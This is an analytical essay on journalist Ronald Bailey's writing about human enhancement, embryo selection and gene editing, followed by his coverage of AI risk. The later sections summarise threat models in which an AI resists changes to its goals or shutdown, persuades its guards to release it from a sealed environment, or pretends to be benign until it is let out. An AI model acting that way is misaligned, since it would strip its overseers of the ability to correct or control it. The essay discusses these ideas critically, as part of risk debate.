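Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, doubts that enhancement would benefit people. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about the new biology, Kass warned of "dehumanization" in 1971 and called for political control of research. He thinks human dignity depends partly on accepting limits, and that a finite life is "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not." His council's 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, argued that people who know they will die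 have cause to get on with what matters, and that healthy old people might never make way for the young.

Bailey replied that American life expectancy rose by about thirty years in the 20th century without making people less loving or less engaged. Borrowing a question from the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel, he asked whether conditions for the virtues are just right at an average life span of 78. If shorter lives made people better, it would seem to follow that we should want shorter lives. To the concern that the old would hold back the young, he answered that Bill Gates started Microsoft at 19 instead of waiting to take over IBM. He added that anyone who found a very long life empty could choose to end it.

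Sandel's question is hard for Kass to answer, but the 20th century is a weaker test than Bailey suggests. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from saving infants and children. By Bailey's own figures, nearly 18 percent of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday. Adults in 1900 could already hope to reach old age, and nobody has yet seen a society in which healthy adults live to 150.

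Kass has also argued that revulsion at a new technology is a reason to be wary of it. Bailey used the same reasoning to argue that the nearly universal wish for a longer, healthier life should count in favor of pursuing one. That is a fair reply to Kass, though anyone who distrusts revulsion as a guide probably shouldn't put much weight on that wish either.

Bailey also tried to show that longer lives would be affordable. He took a journalist's guess of $15,000 a year per person for treatment, or $1.2 trillion for 80 million older Americans. That would be under 1 percent of output in 2077, when one forecast put the economy at $128 trillion. But the forecast requires growth of about 3.4 percent a year from $14 trillion in 2011. At 2 percent, the economy would reach only about $52 trillion. Treating 80 million people would then cost a still manageable 2.3 percent of output, but treating all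 480 million Americans Bailey expected by then would cost about 14 percent.

### Stem cells and the case for trial and error

Stem cells can develop into other kinds of tissue. In 2005 researchers took the most versatile ones from embryos five to seven days old, which destroyed the embryos. Bailey hoped doctors would clone a patient's cells to make embryos, then use the embryos' stem cells to grow transplants that the patient's immune system would accept. Eric Cohen, the editor of *The New Atlantis*, objected in the August debate that embryos are early human lives and that nobody should use them as mere things.

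Bailey answered that about 80 percent of naturally conceived embryos never implant in the womb. This is a bad argument. By his own account, one American infant in five died in the 19th century, and that didn't make it acceptable to kill infants. His better argument, which he gave Ford, was that a more or less normally working human brain makes something a person, and a ball of 150 cells has no brain.

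He also told Ford that South Korean scientists had just made 11 lines of stem cells from cloned human embryos. Within months, investigators at Seoul National University found that the team had fabricated the results, which Bailey could not have known. Soon afterward, the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells similar to embryonic ones, which removed much of the reason for cloning embryos.

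Bailey prefers trial and error, which is also why he objects to the precautionary principle. The best support for this preference is the history of in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. In the 1970s many bioethicists feared that parents would love children conceived this way less. By 2011 more than four million people had been born through IVF and related methods, and Bailey cited research that found IVF families as well adjusted as others.

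Sex selection is a harder example. A Tech Central Station reviewer, quoted in Reason's *Two Cheers for Ronald Bailey's Liberation Biology*, agreed that governments should keep out of these decisions but noted that parents in China and India had used ultrasound to choose boys, so that far more boys than girls were born. Bailey points out in the book that this hasn't happened in the United States. South Korea had the same problem, and its ratio of boys to girls returned to normal. But that took about two decades, and the government had also banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus, so experience alone can't explain the change.

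### Choosing or editing an embryo

The environmental writer Bill McKibben objected in *Enough* (2003) that parents who engineer a child take away the child's freedom. "The person left without any choice at all is the one you've engineered," he wrote. Bailey answers that nobody consents to being born or to the genes they get. He argues that surgeons are right to operate on fetuses with spina bifida, even though the fetuses cannot consent. He thinks parents can presume a child's consent to anything every rational person would want, such as health or intelligence.

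Whether this works depends on whether the parents are choosing an embryo or changing one. In his *Reason* column *Choosing Smart Embryos Isn't Immoral* (2019), Bailey imagines a couple who have two viable embryos and want to implant one. If a test predicts that one would grow up to be more intelligent, and they choose it, they haven't altered anybody. If they had chosen the other embryo, a different child would have been born, so the child they get can't complain of having been denied a better or freer life. McKibben's objection therefore fails here, but Cohen's remains for anyone who thinks the rejected embryo has rights.

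If a scientist instead edits the genes of a single embryo to raise its intelligence, the same child will live with the result, for better or worse, so the parents do need presumed consent. Consent to protection from Alzheimer's is easy to presume, and Bailey extends the presumption to an extra 20 IQ points. The critic in The New Atlantis replied that we wouldn't all be better off as mathematical geniuses, and that Bailey had built his own values into a supposedly neutral argument.

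Bailey seems right about broad abilities, since hardly anyone wishes for a worse memory. He has much less to say about parents who want an obedient child or a seven-foot basketball player. In the 2005 debate, he said parents would try to make their children better, not worse. That is probably true of most parents, but it doesn't protect the children of the rest.

A child might also welcome the trait but object to the risk taken to produce it. Bailey accepts that safety and informed consent are serious grounds for stopping an experiment, and in 2011 he suggested that editing might become acceptable once it was no riskier than IVF. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui fell well short of that standard when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. Any child would want the resistance, but doctors had safer ways to prevent infection, and the edits didn't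 reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people. When a court sentenced He to three years in prison, Bailey wrote in a column listed in Reason's *Human embryo Archives* that He's "moral failings" were no excuse for delaying a technology that could prevent inherited disease.

### How the work was received

"The Battle for Your Brain" answers eight objections to brain-enhancing drugs, including that they are unfair, weaken character and make people inauthentic. Bailey responded to the last objection by arguing that a religious conversion can change a personality too, and nobody thinks converts need deprogramming. The article won the 2004 Southern California Journalism Award for best magazine feature, and *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2004* included his work.

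The journal *Nature Biotechnology* included Bailey in its "Who's who in biotech" in 2006. His Reason biography says the editors shortlisted him among those who had made the "most significant contributions" to biotechnology in ten years. A biography at Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, adds that he was one of 22 people listed in society and ethics, which fits his role as a journalist who contributed to the argument about biotechnology rather than to the science.

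Steve Martinovich of the website Enter Stage Right, quoted in Reason's *In Praise of Liberation Biology*, thought Bailey had mostly beaten his opponents on their own ground but expected the book to end up "preaching to the choir."

### What has happened since

Bailey told Ford in 2005 that the public would come to accept genetic testing of embryos, as it had accepted IVF. This forecast, central to the book's chapter on designer babies, has largely come true in the United States, and companies now test for more than single-gene diseases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, in 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many genes.

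Noema's *Optimized Offspring* describes one firm that charges $2,500 to screen each embryo and another whose sample report lists "IQ: +2 points," far below the 40 points Bailey talked of in 2005. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that doctors shouldn't yet offer it. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) objects that the United States has almost no rules on the practice, while Britain, Germany and France have banned it.

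The forecast of memory drugs has not come true. The publisher's description of *Liberation Biology* (2005), as given in a bibliography entry from CBHD, a Christian bioethics center, promises drugs to boost memory and gains of 20 to 40 years in average life span in the "not-too-distant future." In 2003 Bailey had named three companies working on memory drugs, Cortex, Memory Pharmaceuticals and Targacept, but none brought one to market. The life-span gains are forecast to arrive by the middle of the century, but American life expectancy has risen by less than two years since 2005.

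Bailey's position has barely changed. In a 2017 column listed in Reason's *Neuroethics*, he argued that if mood-altering drugs are ethical, so are brain implants. In 2024 he wrote that parents, not the government, should make decisions about IVF. Reason's *Gene Editing Archives* list an April 2026 column on the ethics of using safe gene therapies to improve the health and cognition of people with Down syndrome.

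Bailey's June 2026 Reason article, *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better*, covers a Las Vegas contest whose organizers let elite athletes take performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. The organizers had raised expectations of world records, but only one athlete beat one. Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against a record of 20.88. Three winners had taken no banned drugs. Bailey called the event "something of a dud," but 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, beating marks that were on average 6.4 years old, and he took this as proof that enhancement works.

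The Center for Genetics and Society's *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* drew the opposite conclusion, that the "utter failure" of the games showed "the flimsiness of transhumanist hopes." Neither conclusion follows from one weekend of racing. The athletes had followed a nine-week drug program instead of the planned 20, so the games weren't much of a test of what the drugs can do. Bailey had no comparison group, and he reports that the 22-year-old swimmer Sohib Khaled set personal bests without taking anything. There is good evidence from elsewhere that testosterone builds muscle, and Gkolomeev swam 0.63 seconds faster at 32 than his official best at 25, but the results don't establish how much of that improvement came from the drugs.

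## Reporting on artificial intelligence since 2007

Bailey has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2007, when few journalists took them seriously. Many of the people who worried about superintelligence, a mind far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, were transhumanists like him, and he reported on them sympathetically for years. By 2014 he thought they had a strong case that superintelligence could destroy humanity. But when prominent technologists called for a six-month pause in AI research in 2023, he told readers to be skeptical of such fears. He has opposed banning AI research throughout.

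### Conference reports, 2007 to 2009

In September 2007 about 600 people met in San Francisco for the Singularity Summit. The singularity is the moment when machines become smarter than people, and its theorists think nobody can foresee what happens after it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, cofounded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, organized the summit. The institute wanted to ensure that any machine smarter than humans would be friendly to them.

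Most of Bailey's report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), summarizes the talks. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, with drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. Bailey commented that, if so, "there are good reasons to doubt" that it would be friendly to people.

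Bailey gave his own opinions near the end. A speaker from the Templeton Foundation argued that people gain power from technology faster than they learn from their culture how to use it. Bailey replied that people had become richer, freer and less violent as their technical powers grew. Another speaker, the bioethicist James Hughes, suggested that perhaps only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey answered that governments are "superhuman psychopaths," responsible for most of the 262 million violent deaths of the 20th century. He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should "hope for and support" the Institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first.

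That is a strange conclusion for a libertarian. If a superintelligence is as powerful as the speakers believed, whoever builds the first one has a monopoly too, and Bailey didn't explain why a small nonprofit would handle it better than a government.

In July 2008 Bailey covered a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford. He disclosed that the host, philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, paid his travel expenses. His first dispatch from the conference for Reason, *TEOTWAWKI!* (short for "the end of the world as we know it"), introduced secular catastrophists alongside believers in the Maya calendar. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, also for Reason, he made fun of keynote speaker Sir Crispin Tickell for worrying about overpopulation and dwindling resources. Tickell told him that the neo-Malthusians were rising again, and Bailey added, "Alas, they always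 do."

Bailey treated the talk on AI differently. His last dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, sets out Yudkowsky's argument at length and almost without irony. Yudkowsky argued that an AI running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and could rewrite its own code, and that humanity would get only one chance to make it friendly. Bailey's only jab was to call Yudkowsky's main recommendation, more mathematical research on friendly AI, "somewhat self-serving." He closed with the historian Arnold Toynbee's remark that humanity's chances of survival were better when it was defenseless against tigers, and added, "I don't think that's right, but it's worth thinking about."

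The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, summing up the same discussions in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), wrote that people had reduced the overall risk but might have increased the large, unlikely risks. This is a problem for Bailey's usual evidence of progress, because longer lives and less violence show that common dangers have shrunk but are little help in judging the risk of a disaster that could happen only once.

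Bailey's report for Reason on the 2009 summit in New York, *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, contains almost none of his own opinions. The investor Peter Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. Bailey estimated that 5 percent chose killer robots and 30 percent feared that the singularity would take too long, though his seven estimates add up to 110 percent. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing a new AI inside a sealed computing environment and releasing it if it turned out to be nice. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that the AI could pretend to be nice until someone let it out.

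### What he accepted in 2014

In 2014 Bailey reviewed two books on artificial intelligence. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* argues that a superintelligence would probably wipe people out, either to remove a threat or to use their atoms for something else. In his Reason review, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, Bailey called the book terrific. He found it convincing that a vastly smarter machine would talk its guards into releasing it, and he thought Barrat made a strong case that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades.

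He also agreed with Barrat that it was infeasible to abandon the research, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed, because a ban would only move the work to rogue regimes and criminal organizations. That argument was more plausible in 2014 than it is now, because the most advanced models need huge data centers full of specialized chips, which a criminal gang could hardly build unnoticed. But a rival government could, so the objection still applies to any ban that the major powers don't all accept.

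Bailey ended the online review by saying that he was "at heart a technological optimist" but that the book had given him much to think about. Reason's print version omits this personal remark and says that Barrat's case should give even the most cheerful optimist pause.

The second book was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Bailey reviewed in *Reason*'s December 2014 issue under the title "Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?" He began with the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I.J. Good's 1965 hypothesis that a machine able to improve itself would rapidly become superintelligent. Good reasoned that people create technology by applying intelligence, so a machine that applied its intelligence to improving that intelligence would get better at making each further improvement. Bailey wrote that the jump from human level to superintelligence might take days, hours or even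 seconds.

Whether it would be that fast depends on how quickly the improvements get harder to find, which the review doesn't discuss. If a machine takes a year to double its ability and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together take only one more year. If each doubling instead takes twice as long as the one before, the machine keeps improving but there is no explosion.

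The control problem is how to make such a machine do what people want. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would resist any attempt to change its goals, so its makers have to get them right before they switch it on. Bailey describes two kinds of solution:

- **Limiting what the machine can do.** Its makers might cut it off from the outside world and use it only as an oracle that answers questions. Bostrom expects that it would eventually persuade somebody to let it out.
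- **Choosing what the machine wants.** This can go wrong if the makers state the goal badly. A machine told to maximize human pleasure might fill vats with human dopamine circuits and drug them forever. Bostrom prefers telling it to do what people would have wished if they "had thought long and hard about it."

Bailey mainly objected that Bostrom dismissed links between brains and computers too quickly. Bostrom thought that implants were medically risky and that the brain's limited processing power would hold back any combined system. Bailey replied that later in the century tiny robots injected into the body might connect brains to massive computing power. The computers would do most of the thinking, and the brain would supply the values and goals.

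This might avoid a conflict between people and machines, but it doesn't solve the control problem. A brain that can't follow the reasoning of a machine a million times faster can't easily check what the machine is doing on its behalf. Bailey noticed a similar problem in 2007, when a speaker promised everyone a brilliant AI adviser on moral questions and he wondered whether he could really ignore its "suggestions." Barrat had also argued that an independent superintelligence would arrive before people could finish upgrading themselves.

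In the review, Bailey wrote that about 10 percent of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting under *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, pointed out that the survey Bailey seemed to be using, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, had found that half of the researchers gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022. Researchers who give it a 10 percent chance don't expect it by then. But another reader checked the survey's graph and found that roughly one researcher in ten did put the chance at 50 percent by about 2020. So Bailey's figure was about right, although he may have reached it by misreading the survey.

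Bailey doubted that rival countries and companies would accept Bostrom's plan to develop superintelligence only for the common good, but he accepted most of Bostrom's other arguments. He wrote that Bostrom was "most likely right" that nobody could turn a superintelligence off or change its goals, and that Bostrom had made a strong case that ensuring humanity's survival after the intelligence explosion is "the essential task of our age."

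### The case against a pause

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. Later that month Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough, and that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that violated a ban.

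In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), a one-page article for Reason's July issue, Bailey argues that people who predict doom have usually been wrong and that a pause would require foresight nobody has. He says GPT-4 is not a superintelligence and can reason only when prompted. He concludes that developers should keep learning by trial and error, as OpenAI said it was doing.

His list of failed prophets starts with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. It also includes Paul Ehrlich, who predicted famine; the Smithsonian's S. Dillon Ripley, who in 1970 expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct before 2000; and the geologist Colin Campbell, who thought declining oil production might lead to war, starvation and possibly human extinction.

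The list shows that experts can be confident and badly wrong about catastrophe, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that AI will kill everybody. It is much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to do so. Any list of extinction forecasts whose dates have passed will contain only failures, because nobody would be left to write the list if one had come true. Bailey also leaves out CFCs, a danger he agreed governments should restrict.

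Russell's forecast isn't clearly a failure, since he gave humanity a one in four chance of survival, and events with those odds often happen. A reader who in 1963 thought Russell's odds and certain survival equally likely to be correct should still have given Russell's odds a one in five chance in 2000. In his 2008 Reason dispatch, Bailey had himself reported how close the world came to disaster in 1995, when Russian officials mistook a Norwegian rocket for an American attack and urged Boris Yeltsin to strike back.

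Bailey can explain why the forecasts about famine and minerals failed by pointing out that high prices reward people for ending a shortage. Nothing quite like that protects people from a machine they can't control. Companies do have a reason to make AI obey their customers, because disobedient products sell badly. But any one company would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from human extinction, so the market gives it too little reason to be careful.

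Forecasts about AI and forecasts by the same people would be more relevant, and some of them support Bailey. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), on a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010." The reviewer correctly added that somebody can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right." Optimists have been wrong too. At the 2007 summit, the entrepreneur Peter Voss told attendees that human-level AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years.

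Bailey reads the letter harshly when he says it amounts to a demand for "nearly perfect foresight." Its signers wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive," and people are often confident without being certain. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and went ahead when they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk skeptical of Bostrom, notes that the physicists could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That makes the letter's standard hard to meet, as Bailey says, but it is also a reason to worry about building such systems.

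Bailey's remark about prompting is now largely out of date. Companies sell AI agents, which take one instruction and then work for hours, planning, writing and running code, and correcting their mistakes. They can do this because a program feeds the model's output and the results of its actions back to it as the next prompt. Hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, though not very well. Someone still has to start most agents, so the remark remains true in a narrow sense, but the need for a prompt is no longer much of a limit.

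The reassurance was weak even then. The oracle that Bailey described in 2014 also only answered questions, and Bostrom thought it could persuade people to let it out. The signers wanted to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so showing that GPT-4 was harmless didn't answer them.

### Trial and error when an error can't be undone

Bailey borrows his last argument from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wanted to release weaker versions of the technology and learn from them, so that the company would never have only "one shot to get it right." This approach is sensible for faults that show up early and do limited harm. For example, a company can retrain a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

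But Bailey had agreed in 2014 that a superintelligence would probably be impossible to switch off. If so, people would have no chance to correct a serious error with one. Practice on weaker systems helps only if stronger ones fail in similar ways, and Kurzweil said in 2009 that a clever machine might behave well until it no longer had to.

*The Lurking Dangers in State Level AI Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 1974 paper on this kind of choice by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They showed that when a decision can't be reversed, even a society indifferent to risk should lean toward caution, because waiting keeps its options open. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck stressed that society also goes without the benefits while it waits, which for AI might include new medicines. So a pause is worth having if people would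 learn enough during it to reduce the danger, and Bailey's best argument against one is that they wouldn't.

Bailey quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone would design controls for future AIs "before we know much about those failure modes." Engineers mostly discover how a system fails by building and using it, and six months of waiting might have taught them very little. Rules that governments write in ignorance can also be hard to repeal. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) makes this case against a report that regretted a missed opportunity to secure the internet in about 1975, before its basic protocol existed, when regulators could hardly have known what to secure.

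Later events support this part of Bailey's case. The laboratories didn't pause, they have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed, so in hindsight a halt in the spring of 2023 looks premature. But this doesn't show when a halt would no longer be premature. The Internet Governance Project itself allows for planning three or four years ahead, and some forecasters now expect superintelligence within that time. Hanson wrote that "now is not the time to regulate A.I.," and Bailey added "He's right," but neither the quotation nor the article includes a way to tell when that time has come.

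### Why did he become less worried?

Bailey opposed bans in 2023 much as he had in 2014, but for a different reason. In 2014 he said that a ban would drive research underground, and in 2023 that nobody knew enough to design one. His view of the danger seems to have changed far more. In the 2023 article, he mentions that some transhumanists fear a superintelligence could escape human control, and replies only that GPT-4 isn't one. He doesn't mention Bostrom's book, which he had praised.

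Bailey may not have changed his mind, since someone can believe both that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and that GPT-4 was nowhere near it. But he also wrote that humanity was approaching "the moment when software can truly think," which should make Bostrom's warning more urgent. He doesn't explain the difference, though he wrote whole articles about why he had changed his mind on global warming.

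One likely reason is politics. Barrat's book ended without any grand proposal for regulation, so in 2014 Bailey could agree that the danger was real without compromising his libertarianism. By 2023 the people raising the alarm wanted a government moratorium, and Yudkowsky wanted airstrikes. Bailey had admitted to hoping that global warming would need no political solution, and the same hope could have influenced his view of AI. That is a guess, though, and his arguments have to be judged separately from it.

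### Since 2023

In May 2024 Reason published *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, which is probably Bailey's work. It repeats "Never do anything for the first time," the title of his 2015 chapter on the precautionary principle. The article criticizes a Hawaii bill that would have explicitly applied the principle to AI and required regulation "even if the supporting evidence is speculative." It relies on political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 argument that forbidding risky trials leaves people with the hazards they already have. It recommends using existing rules such as product liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm their products do.

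This is a strong argument against the Hawaii bill, which would have covered ordinary consumer tools whose failures people can fix. It doesn't apply to the risk of extinction, because liability works only if somebody survives to sue. The article also attacks a California bill on the largest models, saying developers could face criminal penalties if someone misused their AI. That was misleading, since the criminal penalties were for developers who lied to the state about safety.

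Only one signed article by Bailey on AI from these years is easy to find, Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025), about a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It covers competition and computer chips, and Bailey discloses small holdings in Microsoft and Nvidia. He suggests that more efficient models might increase demand for advanced chips, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper.

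A search found nothing under Bailey's name about extinction risk from AI between 2024 and 2026. Reason's *Risk Archives* list his articles from that period on moderate drinking and Covid vaccines. Other writers have covered AI extinction risk for the magazine. The lawyer Neil Chilson replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026). In September 2026, Robby Soave wrote *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* and Steven Greenhut wrote *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?*
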